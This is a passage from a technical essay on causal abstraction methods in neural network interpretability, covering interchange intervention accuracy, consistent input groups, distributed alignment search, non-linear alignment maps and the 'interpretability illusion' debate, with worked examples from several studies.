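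If the site carries only o₃, every pair of inputs that agree on o₄ has an edge. When two inputs disagree on o₄, interventions in both directions succeed only if o₃ is true in both inputs, so a quarter of these pairs have an edge. The graph's density (the share of pairs with an edge) would be about 72%, which is lower than the IIA because one failed direction is enough to remove an edge. The largest clique would consist of the inputs where o₄ is false, three quarters of all inputs. These inputs also dominated the dense group in the experiment.

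Finding the largest clique is NP-hard, and a single failure can break up an otherwise coherent group. The experimenters therefore search for near-cliques with a density of at least 0.98. They start from each of the ten inputs with the most edges, repeatedly add whichever input leaves the group densest, and stop when every possible addition would lower the density below 0.98. They set aside the largest group found and can then search the remaining inputs for another.

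A group can meet this threshold and still include inputs that don't fit. A group of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, and at a density of 0.98 up to 99 of those pairs can lack an edge. One input could therefore have no edge to any of the other 99.

The last step is to train a classifier that predicts which group a new input belongs to. The classifier can use hand-labelled features, such as the truth values of o₁, o₂ and o₃, or features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation as a combination of many features, most of them inactive on any given input. In the logic task, the truth value of o₄ separates the groups. Both kinds of features predict membership well, and the two classifiers largely agree.

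The experimenters then made o₄ a separate variable and repeated the procedure. They found a near-perfect site for o₄ and an earlier, imperfect one, where the split pointed to o₁. They conclude that the network computes (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃ rather than the logically equivalent (o₁ OR o₃) AND (o₂ OR o₃). The near-perfect site for o₄ is good evidence for this, because the second formula never computes o₁ AND o₂.

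### How little 95% agreement guarantees

We might expect a high score to ensure that the algorithm is exactly right on some large set of inputs. Turán's theorem, a result in graph theory from 1941, shows how small that set can be. Suppose we want as many edges as possible without creating a clique of more than r nodes. The theorem says that we should divide the nodes into r groups of nearly equal size and join two nodes only if they belong to different groups. The density of this graph is about 1 − 1/r, so a graph of density d must contain a clique of about

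$$
\frac{1}{1-d}
$$

nodes, and the theorem guarantees nothing larger.

At a density of 95%, the largest consistent set can have as few as 20 inputs. Suppose 1,000 inputs are divided into 20 groups of 50, and swaps fail within each group but succeed between groups. Each input then fails with only 49 of the other 999, so about 95% of pairs agree, but a consistent set can include only one input from each group. No other arrangement with 95% agreement has a largest consistent set of fewer than 20 inputs.

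This would be a strange pattern for a real network, but the score doesn't exclude it. Other arrangements of about the same number of failures allow much larger consistent sets:

| How the failures fall among 1,000 inputs | Pairs that agree | Largest consistent set |
|---|---|---|
| 25 inputs fail with every other input | 95% | 975 |
| Failures are scattered at random | 95% | At most about 120 |
| Inputs fail within 20 equal groups | 95% | 20 |

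In the first row, we can describe the network accurately by making an exception for 25 inputs. In the second, no exception helps much, and "the algorithm, plus noise" is the better description. We therefore learn something from the size of the largest consistent set that we can't learn from the score. For example, Geiger and colleagues found a consistent set of 383 examples among 1,000 in BERT, and Turán's theorem would guarantee a set of that size only if more than 99.8% of pairs agreed.

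The guarantee of 20 inputs also assumes that a pair that fails in one direction fails in the other too. IIA counts the two directions separately, so if every failing pair fails in only one direction, an IIA of 95% means that 10% of pairs lack an edge, and the guaranteed set shrinks to 10 inputs.

### An algorithm that fits some positions

The graph for a real language task shows failures that are neither scattered nor due to a few odd inputs. Gemma 2 2B reads a list of ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answers a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The positional hypothesis is that the model finds the relevant sentence's position in the list, then retrieves the name at that position. The experimenters tested this by copying the whole activation at the last token in layer 15.

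Among 512 prompts that the model answers correctly, only 24% of pairs had an edge. The dense group consisted mainly of questions about the first three sentences or the last one. Questions about the fourth to ninth sentences mostly fell outside it.

A classifier that uses only the position turns this into the simple rule that the hypothesis holds for positions 1, 2, 3 and 10. On new inputs that satisfy the rule, IIA is 90% and the density of the graph is 81%. Since 81% is 90% squared, this is what we would expect if failures in the two directions were unrelated. A classifier that uses sparse autoencoder features reaches an IIA of 98% and a density of 97%.

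These results do support a narrower claim. If the ten positions are equally common, a site with no effect would score 25% within the four favoured positions, far below 90%. But the rule covers only 40% of inputs, and swaps between those inputs make up 16% of all pairs.

### Several mechanisms on one input

The failures at the middle positions have a different explanation. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that the positional mechanism is weak there. They then proposed that the model also uses two other mechanisms, and designed pairs of inputs for which each mechanism would produce a different answer.

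In one pair, the base is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The source is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" The answer to the base after the swap depends on what the copied state carries:

- **Position:** the source asks about the second person in the list, and the second person in the base loves "jam".
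- **The queried word (the lexical mechanism):** the source asks about Ann, who loves "ale" in the base.
- **A pointer to the answer (the reflexive mechanism):** the source's answer is "pie", which also appears in the base, so the answer is "pie".
- **Nothing relevant:** the answer remains "tea".

With 20 such clauses in the list, the positional mechanism determines the answer almost alone at the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounts for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers. Many of the other answers come from nearby positions, as they would if the model represented position imprecisely.

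The contributions of the other two mechanisms depend on the answer's position in its clause. The lexical mechanism matters more when the answer comes last, and the reflexive mechanism matters more when it comes first, because a language model processes text from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", information about "tea" cannot reach the earlier word "Tim", so the model has to get from "tea" to "Tim" another way.

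A pointer to "pie" and the finished answer "pie" would give the same result in this test. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose sources whose answer, such as "cod", doesn't appear in the base. When they copied the state just before the model retrieves the answer, the model did not output "cod", as we would expect if that state held a pointer, since the base has no "cod" to point to. The model did output "cod" when they copied the state one layer later.

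They then built a causal model in which all three mechanisms act at once. It gives the candidate answer from clause i the score

$$
Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbb{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbb{1}\{i=i_R\}
$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses that the three mechanisms select, and the $w$ terms are weights learned from data. The positional term is a bell curve whose width σ depends on the position, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring clauses. The other two terms each raise the score of a single clause. A higher score means a more probable answer.

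Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities with the network's own, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The combined model scored 0.95 on average. The positional mechanism alone, with no blurring, scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all clauses as equally likely. When blurring was removed from the combined model, so that its positional term supported only one clause, the score fell to about 0.85.

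Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged the model's probabilities over 150 swaps for each combination of clauses before comparing them, so the 0.95 describes typical behaviour and not the answer to a particular prompt. It is therefore not an IIA of 95%. The result would be hard to express as an IIA, which requires the algorithm to give one correct answer for each swap.

Restricting the positional claim to fewer inputs works at the ends of the list, where one mechanism dominates. In the middle, all three mechanisms can affect the answer to the same question, so restricting the inputs doesn't help and the claim needs more variables.

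The choice of base and source pairs can hide all of this. Suppose the source repeats the base's list exactly and changes only the question, from Tim to Ann. Position, queried word and pointer then all give "ale". If the model answers "ale", the swap counts as a success for the positional hypothesis, whichever mechanism produced the answer.

### Consistent groups in which nothing should change

The 2021 study accepted a consistent set only if some swap within it should change the output, because otherwise a site with no effect would pass. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020), which introduced the search for consistent sets, already had this requirement. Its algorithm for judging pairs of sentences has one two-valued variable that records which of two words, such as "tree" and "elm", is more general, and the search kept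 only sets that contained both values.

The search found sets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples from about 7 million swaps at one location in BERT. If each swap had randomized BERT's answer, the expected number of sets larger than 20 would have been less than one in 100 million. Random successes therefore can't explain these sets, though some structured alternatives might. The largest set also had a recognizable theme, containing only 13 of the dataset's 69 distinct specific words.

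Some groups in *Bucketing the Good Apples* don't meet this condition. In the logic task, the second group contains only inputs where o₄ is true, so the output is always true and swapping it between two of these inputs should never change anything. In the later test of o₄, the dense group contains only inputs where o₁ is false, so o₄ is always false and again no swap should have an effect. The high scores within these groups are therefore little evidence about the site. The useful evidence is that swaps between the groups fail, and that direct searches then found sites for o₃ and o₁.

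The same problem is more serious in the experiment on factual recall, where Llama 3.1 8B completes prompts such as "People in Paris speak". The cities come from the RAVEL benchmark. The experimenters trained a subspace to carry a city's language separately from its country, continent and other attributes. The subspace's IIA on new inputs was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs in the graph had an edge. The search found two dense groups, English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. The other cities formed a diffuse group with a very low score.

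*Bucketing the Good Apples* concludes that the subspace separates a few large language groups but has lost the finer distinctions between languages. However, a subspace with no effect could produce the same pattern. If both cities are English-speaking, the answer should be "English" before and after the swap, so a swap that changes nothing scores 100%. Such a swap always fails when the cities have different languages. The overall score would then be the proportion of pairs with the same language, and the largest consistent groups would be the most common languages.

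Swapping the subspace's values between an English-speaking and a Spanish-speaking city would distinguish these explanations. The base's answer will stay the same if the subspace does nothing, but some swaps should change it if the subspace separates the two languages in a way the model uses.

### One algorithm for each group of inputs

A researcher who finds that an algorithm fits only some inputs can look for another algorithm for the rest. Pîslar and colleagues studied this in GPT-2 small, which they trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, they could locate each number separately. By layer 11, only the total remained. Between these layers, every partial description, such as "the first two numbers have been added", had an intermediate score. These scores led them to match different inputs with different algorithms, as described earlier.

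In their combined causal model, the input determines which algorithm applies. For example, the model might start by adding the first two numbers when x is at most 3, and the last two when x is between 4 and 6. The remaining inputs go to a trivial algorithm whose only variable is the total. This algorithm always fits because swapping the total replaces one answer with another, so its fit is not evidence of how the network finds the answer.

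Pîslar and colleagues report the strength of a hypothesis alongside its IIA. Strength is the share of inputs assigned to algorithms other than the trivial one. A greedy search assigns each algorithm as many inputs as possible while keeping the IIA above a chosen threshold. On the adding task, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than single algorithms at thresholds of 90% and above.

In their other task, GPT-2 small evaluates logical expressions with two truth values, an AND or an OR, and three optional NOTs, which makes 64 inputs. With a threshold of 100%, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs. Some combinations of algorithms covered 75%, and one covered 88%.

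Part of this gain may not come from any effect of the sites. Half of the 64 inputs share any given value of the first truth value, and swapping it within that half should never change the output, so a site with no effect would also fit half of the inputs perfectly. A second site with no effect, aligned with another true-or-false variable, could fit half of the remaining inputs, bringing the total to 75%. Two such sites could not reach 88% if each received one group of inputs. The actual sites also do better over the whole task, where every algorithm covered all 64 inputs at a threshold of 80%, while a site with no effect would score about 75%. The sites therefore have some of the predicted effect, but a coverage of 75% is weak evidence of how much.

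Dividing the inputs also reduces the number of swaps that the score covers, because the search scores each algorithm only on pairs within its own group. If one algorithm takes 50% of the inputs and another takes 25%, their perfect scores cover 25% + 6.25%, or about 31%, of all pairs. The test omits swaps between the groups, although these would show whether the groups use different variables.

### Whether restricting the claim rescues any hypothesis

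Dropping inputs after seeing which ones fail can make almost any hypothesis look good. Even if 24% of the pairs among 512 prompts had an edge at random, we would expect to find seven prompts that agree perfectly. If we choose a group for its high score, that score is therefore not an independent test of the hypothesis.

The correction that Asiaee recommends for searches over many locations is not practical here, because 512 prompts have 2⁵¹² subsets. Turning the group into a rule and testing it on new inputs is much easier, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* does with its classifiers. If the failures were random, inputs selected by a rule would agree no more often than any others. In the entity task, selecting new inputs by the rule about positions raised agreement from 24% to 81%, so the boundary that the rule describes is real.

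A successful classifier doesn't show that the site's label is right. In the logic task, a classifier could predict perfectly where the site carries "the output", but it would still be more accurate to say that the site carries o₃ everywhere. A successful classifier also doesn't show that the site has any effect. In the language task, a classifier predicted the groups with 90% accuracy from features of the model's activations. Those activations therefore contain information about a city's language, but the groups would be just as easy to predict if the trained subspace did nothing.

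The evidence the classifier uses also matters. Anyone can check a claim like "the hypothesis holds for questions about the first three sentences and the last" by reading the prompt. The classifier based on sparse autoencoder features scored higher, but its rule refers to the model's internal features. Unless someone can say what those features represent, the restricted claim comes close to "the algorithm applies where a classifier predicts that it will". A classifier can also raise the IIA by accepting fewer inputs, so a comparison between two classifiers should include the share of inputs each accepts.

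The new inputs in these tests come from the same templates as the old ones, but a boundary may move when the prompts change. Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences between the clauses of a similar task. With 10,000 tokens of filler, Gemma 2 2B had almost no positional information about the first half of the list, apart from the first clause. A rule that includes the second and third positions would probably fail on such prompts.

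In Asiaee's terms, a researcher who restricts the inputs has replaced the declared distribution of inputs with a narrower one. The 98% then describes only the accepted inputs, and the score for the original claim about all inputs does not change.

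## How fitting the alignment affects the evidence

Researchers can also raise a score by choosing the alignment after seeing which swaps succeed. The hand-built conjunction network scored 81.25% when we aligned the two variables with its hidden units, and 100% after a linear recoding of the same units. In a large network nobody knows the right recoding in advance, so researchers search for one and report the best score they find.

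An accuracy score for a fitted alignment is weaker evidence than the same score for an alignment fixed in advance. This is partly because luck inflates the best score among many alignments, just as it does among many locations. Testing on new input pairs would reveal a lucky alignment, because its score would fall.

If we search a rich enough class of alignments, we may find one that scores 100% on every pair even though the network does nothing like the algorithm. Testing on new pairs would not reveal this problem. How serious it is depends on the class, so we need to know what the search can change.

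### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to replace trial-and-error search over groups of neurons. The paper illustrates the method with another network for logical conjunction, whose weights rotate its two inputs by 20 degrees. With True coded as 1 and False as 0, the hidden units hold (−0.34, 0.94) on the input (False, True) and (0.60, 1.28) on (True, True). The network outputs True if the two values sum to more than 1.8.

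Take (False, True) as the base and (True, True) as the source, and swap the variable for the first input. The algorithm outputs True. If we copy only the first hidden unit, the network holds (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so it outputs False. A distributed interchange intervention makes the swap in rotated coordinates instead:

1. Rotate both hidden states by −20 degrees. The base becomes (0, 1) and the source becomes (1, 1).
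2. Replace the base's first coordinate with the source's, which gives (1, 1).
3. Rotate back, which gives (0.60, 1.28).
4. Let the network continue. The values add up to 1.88, so it outputs True, as predicted.

If we work through all 32 single swaps, 30 succeed with the original units and all 32 succeed with the rotated coordinates. In general, the new hidden state is

$$
h' = R^{-1}\big(P_0 R\,h_b + P_1 R\,h_s\big)
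$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source, and $R$ is the rotation. $P_1$ keeps the coordinates aligned with the variable and sets the others to zero, and $P_0$ does the opposite.

We could write down $R$ here because we knew the weights, but DAS learns it. The experimenter starts with an arbitrary rotation, performs swaps on many pairs, and measures the probability the network gives to the answer that the algorithm predicts. Gradient descent then adjusts $R$ to increase that probability.

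| Part of the analysis | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| The network's weights and the algorithm | They stay fixed |
| The layer and the number of dimensions to swap | The researcher chooses them, often after trying several |
| The rotation | Gradient descent fits it to the algorithm's predictions |
| The network's output on new pairs after a swap | The researcher tests it against the algorithm |
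| The value that the subspace represents | DAS checks it only through the output |

The training objective is close to IIA, so a high IIA on the training pairs mainly shows that the search for an alignment succeeded. The main tables in the 2023 paper report training-data scores from the best of three runs. The search can also involve many free parameters. Choosing one direction in a 768-dimensional space takes 767, and choosing a 256-dimensional subspace takes 131,072 (256 × 512).

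Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. For the algorithm that first decides whether each pair matches, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100%, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%.

They also found a perfect alignment in BERT for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But when they trained a second rotation inside the aligned subspace, they found a part that encoded the identity of the first word, with an IIA of 98%. They concluded that the subspace stored the two words and not the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so the original test would succeed in either case. The same check on the equality network scored about 50%, which suggests that this network had reduced a pair of objects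 to "same" or "different".

A perfect score for a large subspace does not show that the network has already computed the variable there, because the subspace may hold everything that later layers need to compute it.

### Any algorithm can fit if the map is unrestricted

A rotation is a restricted way of recoding activations, and the definition of abstraction does not require it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if we allow any invertible map within each layer. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that meets five assumptions:

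- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them. This holds for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, and for every possible answer, some state of that layer makes the network give that answer clearly, without a tie.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each variable its own unit in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
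- The network solves the task.

The fit is perfect for all swaps, including joint ones, of states that the network's inputs can produce.

A network that adds three digits illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose one of its layers has a different state for each of the 1,000 inputs. We recode the layer so that each coordinate alone identifies the input. For example, (1, 3, 5) becomes (135, 135) and (4, 5, 6) becomes (456, 456). We then align the algorithm's variable with the first coordinate.

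With (1, 3, 5) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the swap gives (456, 135). This combination identifies both inputs, so we can work out what the algorithm would output. No ordinary run produces it, so we are free to map it back to activations from which the network gives that output. We choose activations that lead to 14 if the algorithm's variable is x + y, 13 if it is x + z, and 12 if it is y + z. With maps defined this way, all three algorithms score 100% on the same network.

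Infinitely many activation states lead to each answer, so every combination can have its own state and the map stays invertible. For an algorithm with variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

A map like this is a lookup table with an entry for every pair of inputs. The map contains the algorithm, so the network only has to keep the inputs distinct and supply states that lead to each answer. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as extreme overfitting, and the theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

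If we allow such maps, though, saying that one of these networks implements the algorithm tells us only that it solves the task. The three algorithms for adding digits were supposed to be competing explanations of the same correct answers, but the test can no longer distinguish between them.

### Near-perfect scores in networks with random weights

Sutter and colleagues then tried to learn flexible maps in practice, using invertible neural networks for the non-linear ones. The table compares three types of map on hierarchical equality, for the algorithm that decides whether each pair matches. The first two rows come from the 2023 DAS study and the third from Sutter and colleagues. They also reproduced the linear maps' decline in accuracy in later layers.

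| Type of map | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 60% | 56% | 52% |
| Linear (DAS, 8 dimensions) | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Non-linear | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |

A site with no effect scores about 50% on this task. With linear maps, we would conclude that the equalities are available in the first layer and lost by the third, but that difference between layers disappears with non-linear maps.

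The most flexible maps also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights. For the name-completion task, where the proposed variable records the order in which the names appear, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With non-linear maps, IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. Linear maps came close to 100% only in a fully trained model, and their scores during training roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

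These random networks fall outside the theorem because they don't solve the task, but they keep most of the information about their input. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly produces different activations for different inputs. A flexible map can therefore learn to read the order of the names from the activations and write back a state that leads to the right name, so the network solves the task only with the map's help.

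An invertible map cannot improve the network's ordinary answers, because recoding a state, swapping nothing and undoing the recoding gives back the original state. Exact abstraction requires the algorithm and the network to agree even when nothing is swapped, so an algorithm that solves the task is not an exact abstraction of a random network, even when the sampled IIA is 100%. Reporting ordinary accuracy next to IIA would show that the random network fails the task. It would not help with a trained network that gets the right answers using a different algorithm.

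All the scores from Sutter and colleagues are for test data that the maps had not seen. For name completion, no sentence appeared in both the training and the test set. A held-out test like this rules out a lookup table of training pairs, but a flexible map can learn a general rule, and the rule then works on new sentences too. We therefore cannot infer from a high held-out score that the network contains the rule. (When the test sentences used only new names, the random network's alignment failed and the trained network's did not, so transfer to new kinds of input is a more demanding test.)

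### The dispute over dormant pathways

Linear maps can also give misleading evidence. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that swapping a subspace can make a model behave as if a feature had changed, by activating a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs. The swap relies partly on activations that have no effect on the output. They called this an interpretability illusion. They looked for additional evidence that would show a subspace to be faithful, and did not conclude that subspace swaps are useless.

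Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, worked through the original toy example. A network copies a number x to its output through three hidden units. On every input, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is

$$
0\cdot H_1 + 2\cdot H_2 + 1\cdot H_3 .
$$

The network ignores H₁, and H₂ is always zero, so only H₃ carries x to the output. Suppose we swap along the direction halfway between H₁ and H₂. If x is 1 in the base input and 5 in the source input, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had replaced x. The swap succeeds for every pair, so this direction has an IIA of 100%, even though it doesn't include H₃.

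Makelov and colleagues proposed a way to detect such cases. They split the direction into a part that does not affect the next layer and a part that does, then swap along only the second part. If the effect shrinks a lot, they classify the direction as illusory. Wu and colleagues showed that H₃ fails this test. The part of H₃'s direction that does not affect the next layer is large, and swapping along the rest keeps only 20% of the effect.

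The halfway direction keeps 40%, so in this example the test ranks the supposedly illusory direction above the correct one. Wu and colleagues add that the original implementation rescales the two parts to unit length, which they say would make H₃ look worse. By our arithmetic, rescaling restores the full effect for both directions, so the test does not single out H₃ with rescaling either.

We can't identify illusions just by rejecting swaps that push activations outside their normal range, because almost any swap of part of a state breaks some correlation that holds in ordinary runs. The state (3, 2, 1) never occurs in an ordinary run, because H₂ is always zero. But swapping H₃ alone gives (1, 0, 5), which never occurs either, because H₁ and H₃ are always equal.

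Holding H₂ at zero during the swap separates the two directions, because the halfway direction then has no effect while H₃ still works. This is the same kind of test as holding backup components at their original values. But this test assumes that H₂ is a meaningful unit. If we use the halfway direction and the direction at right angles to it as coordinates, the network's output becomes x − x + x. None of the three terms is dormant in this description; two of them cancel, and the swap replaces the first. Wu and colleagues made a similar point when they described the toy network as copying its input in two ways at once.

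Wu and colleagues also criticized the evidence from real models. On name completion, the directions that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's feed-forward layers had IIAs between 0% and 4.2%, although the model is right 91.6% of the time. The effects had appeared much larger because Makelov and colleagues measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, half of the preference is gone, but the model still gives the same answer. Wu and colleagues found a direction with an IIA of 70% in the main stream of activations between layers.

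In the experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues objected that such a direction is likely to overfit, and that the implied algorithm, "return the source's answer", describes any model that gives an answer. Their objection is right about the general claim, but it doesn't affect the toy example, because the halfway direction works on every input.

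The disagreement later narrowed, and Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also an author of the 2024 conference version of the original paper. Sutter and colleagues report that Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald argued in 2025 that whether such cases are illusions depends on the definition of causality. Both directions in the toy network work equally well for predicting or controlling the output. Which one describes how x reaches the output in ordinary runs depends on whether we treat neurons as the real parts of the network.

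### Several explanations with perfect scores

Restricting the search to groups of neurons does not guarantee a single answer either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive or, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested every possible alignment between two candidate algorithms and groups of units, and found 159 with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

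Larger networks had more perfect alignments. Increasing the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions.

Some of this multiplicity is harmless. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in where they place the same algorithm in the network. But if a network stores a variable in one layer and copies it to the next, both alignments are correct. Two algorithms can also both be correct if one leaves out a variable that the other includes, such as when one computes only the first of the two equalities.

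Two algorithms with different intermediate steps can both reach 100%, which is more worrying. But the exclusive-or task has only four inputs, and so only 16 ordered pairs for each variable, which gives a wrong algorithm few chances to fail. The million pairs in the adding task are much harder to satisfy by accident. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to large models, but they think anyone who believes the results don't apply should explain why.

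They doubt that preferring simpler explanations would solve the problem, because rejecting an algorithm for having one more node than another seems arbitrary. They suggest that researchers state the purpose of the explanation, or require it to account for more of the network's states. In 2025 they also thought the dispute over dormant pathways called for clarifying what the explanation is for.

### Limiting and calibrating the search

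The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks whose algorithm they knew. The task has three conditions, a, b and c, and its answer is (a AND b) OR (b AND c). A network can compute the two ANDs first, or it can compute a OR c first and then compute (a OR c) AND b. They used interchange intervention training to make networks store the variables of one algorithm in fixed neurons of the second layer, then searched for both algorithms there.

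| Algorithm the network learned | Linear map, correct algorithm | Linear map, other algorithm | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ANDs, then OR | About 100% | About 75% | Almost no difference between algorithms |
| OR, then AND | About 100% | About 65% | About 100% for both |

A site with no effect would score about 50% here. Only the linear maps identified the correct algorithm both times. This is good evidence for limiting the map, but the experiment also favours linear maps, because training put each variable into its own neurons. If a network stores a variable in a non-linear code, a linear search may miss it and give a correct algorithm a low score.

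A restricted alignment map can miss real variables, but without restrictions the map can find variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They say their results make the linear assumption intuitively attractive for name completion, but that they have no formal argument for it. Researchers who trained probes had the same problem, since a powerful probe may learn the task by itself. They never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

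Linear maps can also exploit random structure if there is enough of it. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks that took 16 numbers as input and performed at chance on hierarchical equality. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the input. To describe the search, we therefore need the size of the layer and the number of dimensions the search can swap, as well as the fact that the map is linear.

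A control with random weights measures this directly. The experimenter repeats the entire search on an untrained copy of the network, fitting the same kind of map with the same amount of training. If the search also reaches 100% there, a score of 100% on the trained network is no evidence for the algorithm. Replacing the learned rotation with a random one, as in the earlier study of Alpaca, is a weaker control because it shows roughly what an arbitrary site scores, but not what a search could achieve.

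Random weights are still an imperfect comparison. The two smallest Pythia models scored lower after full training than before it, perhaps because the relevant information was harder to extract from their final activations. A trained network that has discarded irrelevant information may therefore leave less information for a flexible map to use than a random network does. In that case, a trained network scoring no higher than the random one would not show that the algorithm is wrong.

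Comparing rival algorithms provides a more specific test, as long as the search for each uses the same layers, subspace sizes, type of map, number of training pairs and number of restarts. If a researcher tunes the search for a favoured algorithm and tries each rival once, the difference in scores partly reflects the tuning. In the DAS study, an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object never scored above 55%, while the algorithm that computes both equalities reached 100% with the same procedure.

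Some algorithms are harder to fit than others, even with equal effort. The identity algorithm's variable is the first object, a list of four numbers, whereas an equality has only two values. Even non-linear maps scored about 50% for the identity algorithm. Sutter and colleagues found that IIA on the training data stayed below 55% with 1,280,000 training examples but exceeded 99% with only 1,000. They suspect that the maps lacked the capacity for the larger set. The low score may therefore reflect the limits of the search, and comparing algorithms with similarly complex variables is fairer.

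### What a general claim has to specify

When a researcher reports the result of a search, the score is a maximum over the class of alignments that the search could reach:

$$
\max_{\pi\in\mathcal{A}}\ \mathrm{IIA}(\mathcal{H},\mathcal{L},\pi)
$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the class of alignments and $\pi$ is one alignment in it. In practice the search may miss the best alignment, so the reported score can be lower than the maximum. Enlarging $\mathcal{A}$ cannot lower the maximum, and with unrestricted maps it reaches 100% for every algorithm the theorem covers.

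How we found the alignment matters less for a claim about one prompt than for a general claim such as "the network computes V and uses it." If a swap changes the answer to a prompt, the layer's original state made a difference to that answer, even if we tried a thousand directions before finding one that worked. The general claim implies that the swap works because of the network and not because of our choice of direction.

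A type-level claim has to state the class of alignments searched. For example, "the network computes whether the subject is plural" could become "one linear direction in the output of layer 8 encodes whether the subject is plural, and swapping along it changes the verb as predicted in 95% of new pairs". The researcher should report the accuracy the same search reaches on a network with random weights and for the best rival algorithm. Publishing the direction also helps, because others can then test a fixed alignment on new pairs without having to allow for the search.

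## From tested inputs to a claim about function

Suppose a researcher fixes an alignment, tests it on new pairs of prompts such as "The manager" and "The managers", and measures an IIA of 95%. This score alone does not establish that this part of the network has the function of computing whether the subject is plural. To reach that conclusion, the researcher needs further premises, both to extend the result to untested prompts, including prompts of other kinds, and to infer what the part is for.

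| Extension | Further premise | How the premise can fail |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the same template | The tested pairs are a random sample of the pairs the claim covers, and the researcher did not use them to fit the alignment | The sample contains only common nouns |
| New kinds of prompt | The differences between old and new prompts do not affect how the network stores and uses the variable | In questions, the network stores number somewhere else |
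| A function | The part itself works out the variable, and some standard determines when it gets the variable wrong | The part only passes on a value that earlier layers worked out |

For new prompts from the same template, random sampling and a held-out test are enough, within the margin of error. New kinds of prompt raise a problem that researchers in causal inference call transportability, which is whether an effect measured in one population also holds in another. The easy case is a population that contains the same templates in different proportions. If template k has an IIA of $a_k$ and makes up a share $p'_k$ of the new population, and both inputs of a pair always come from the same template, then

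$$
\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{new}}=\sum_k p'_k\,a_k .
$$

If IIA is 98% on statements and 80% on questions, an even mixture scores 89% and a mixture with 90% questions scores 81.8%, assuming the success rate within each template stays the same. The formula can't be applied to an untested template, because its $a_k$ is unknown.

### Sensitive and insensitive causation

A causal relation can be real and still fail to hold when circumstances change. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, calls a causal claim sensitive if it holds in the actual circumstances but would fail if those circumstances differed in various ways.

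The claim that Suzy's rock broke a bottle by hitting it is fairly insensitive to background conditions, since the rock would also have broken the bottle at another time, in another place or in warmer weather. Suppose instead that Billy has promised to throw a rock at the bottle if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle breaks. The breakage depends on the scratch, but the scratch would not have led to it if Billy had made no promise.

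Woodward also describes a genotype that leads to a certain trait if the average temperature in the first week of prenatal development is between 15°C and 18°C, and to other traits at all other temperatures the organism can survive. A laboratory that kept every embryo at 16°C would see only the first trait, however many embryos it studied.

Woodward distinguishes the invariance of a relation from its sensitivity. Invariance, which a relation needs in order to be causal at all, concerns whether it holds under interventions on the cause. Sensitivity concerns whether it changes with background conditions, meaning factors other than the cause and the effect. In an interchange test, the swap intervenes on the cause, and the template is part of the background. A high IIA on one template is therefore good evidence of invariance, but more swaps within that template can't show whether the relation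 holds on other templates.

An insensitive relation can still have exceptions. The second law of thermodynamics has exceptions, but it holds for almost all initial positions and speeds of the molecules in a mole of gas. Similarly, an alignment that scores 93% on each of twenty templates may be much less sensitive than one that scores 100% on the only template tested.

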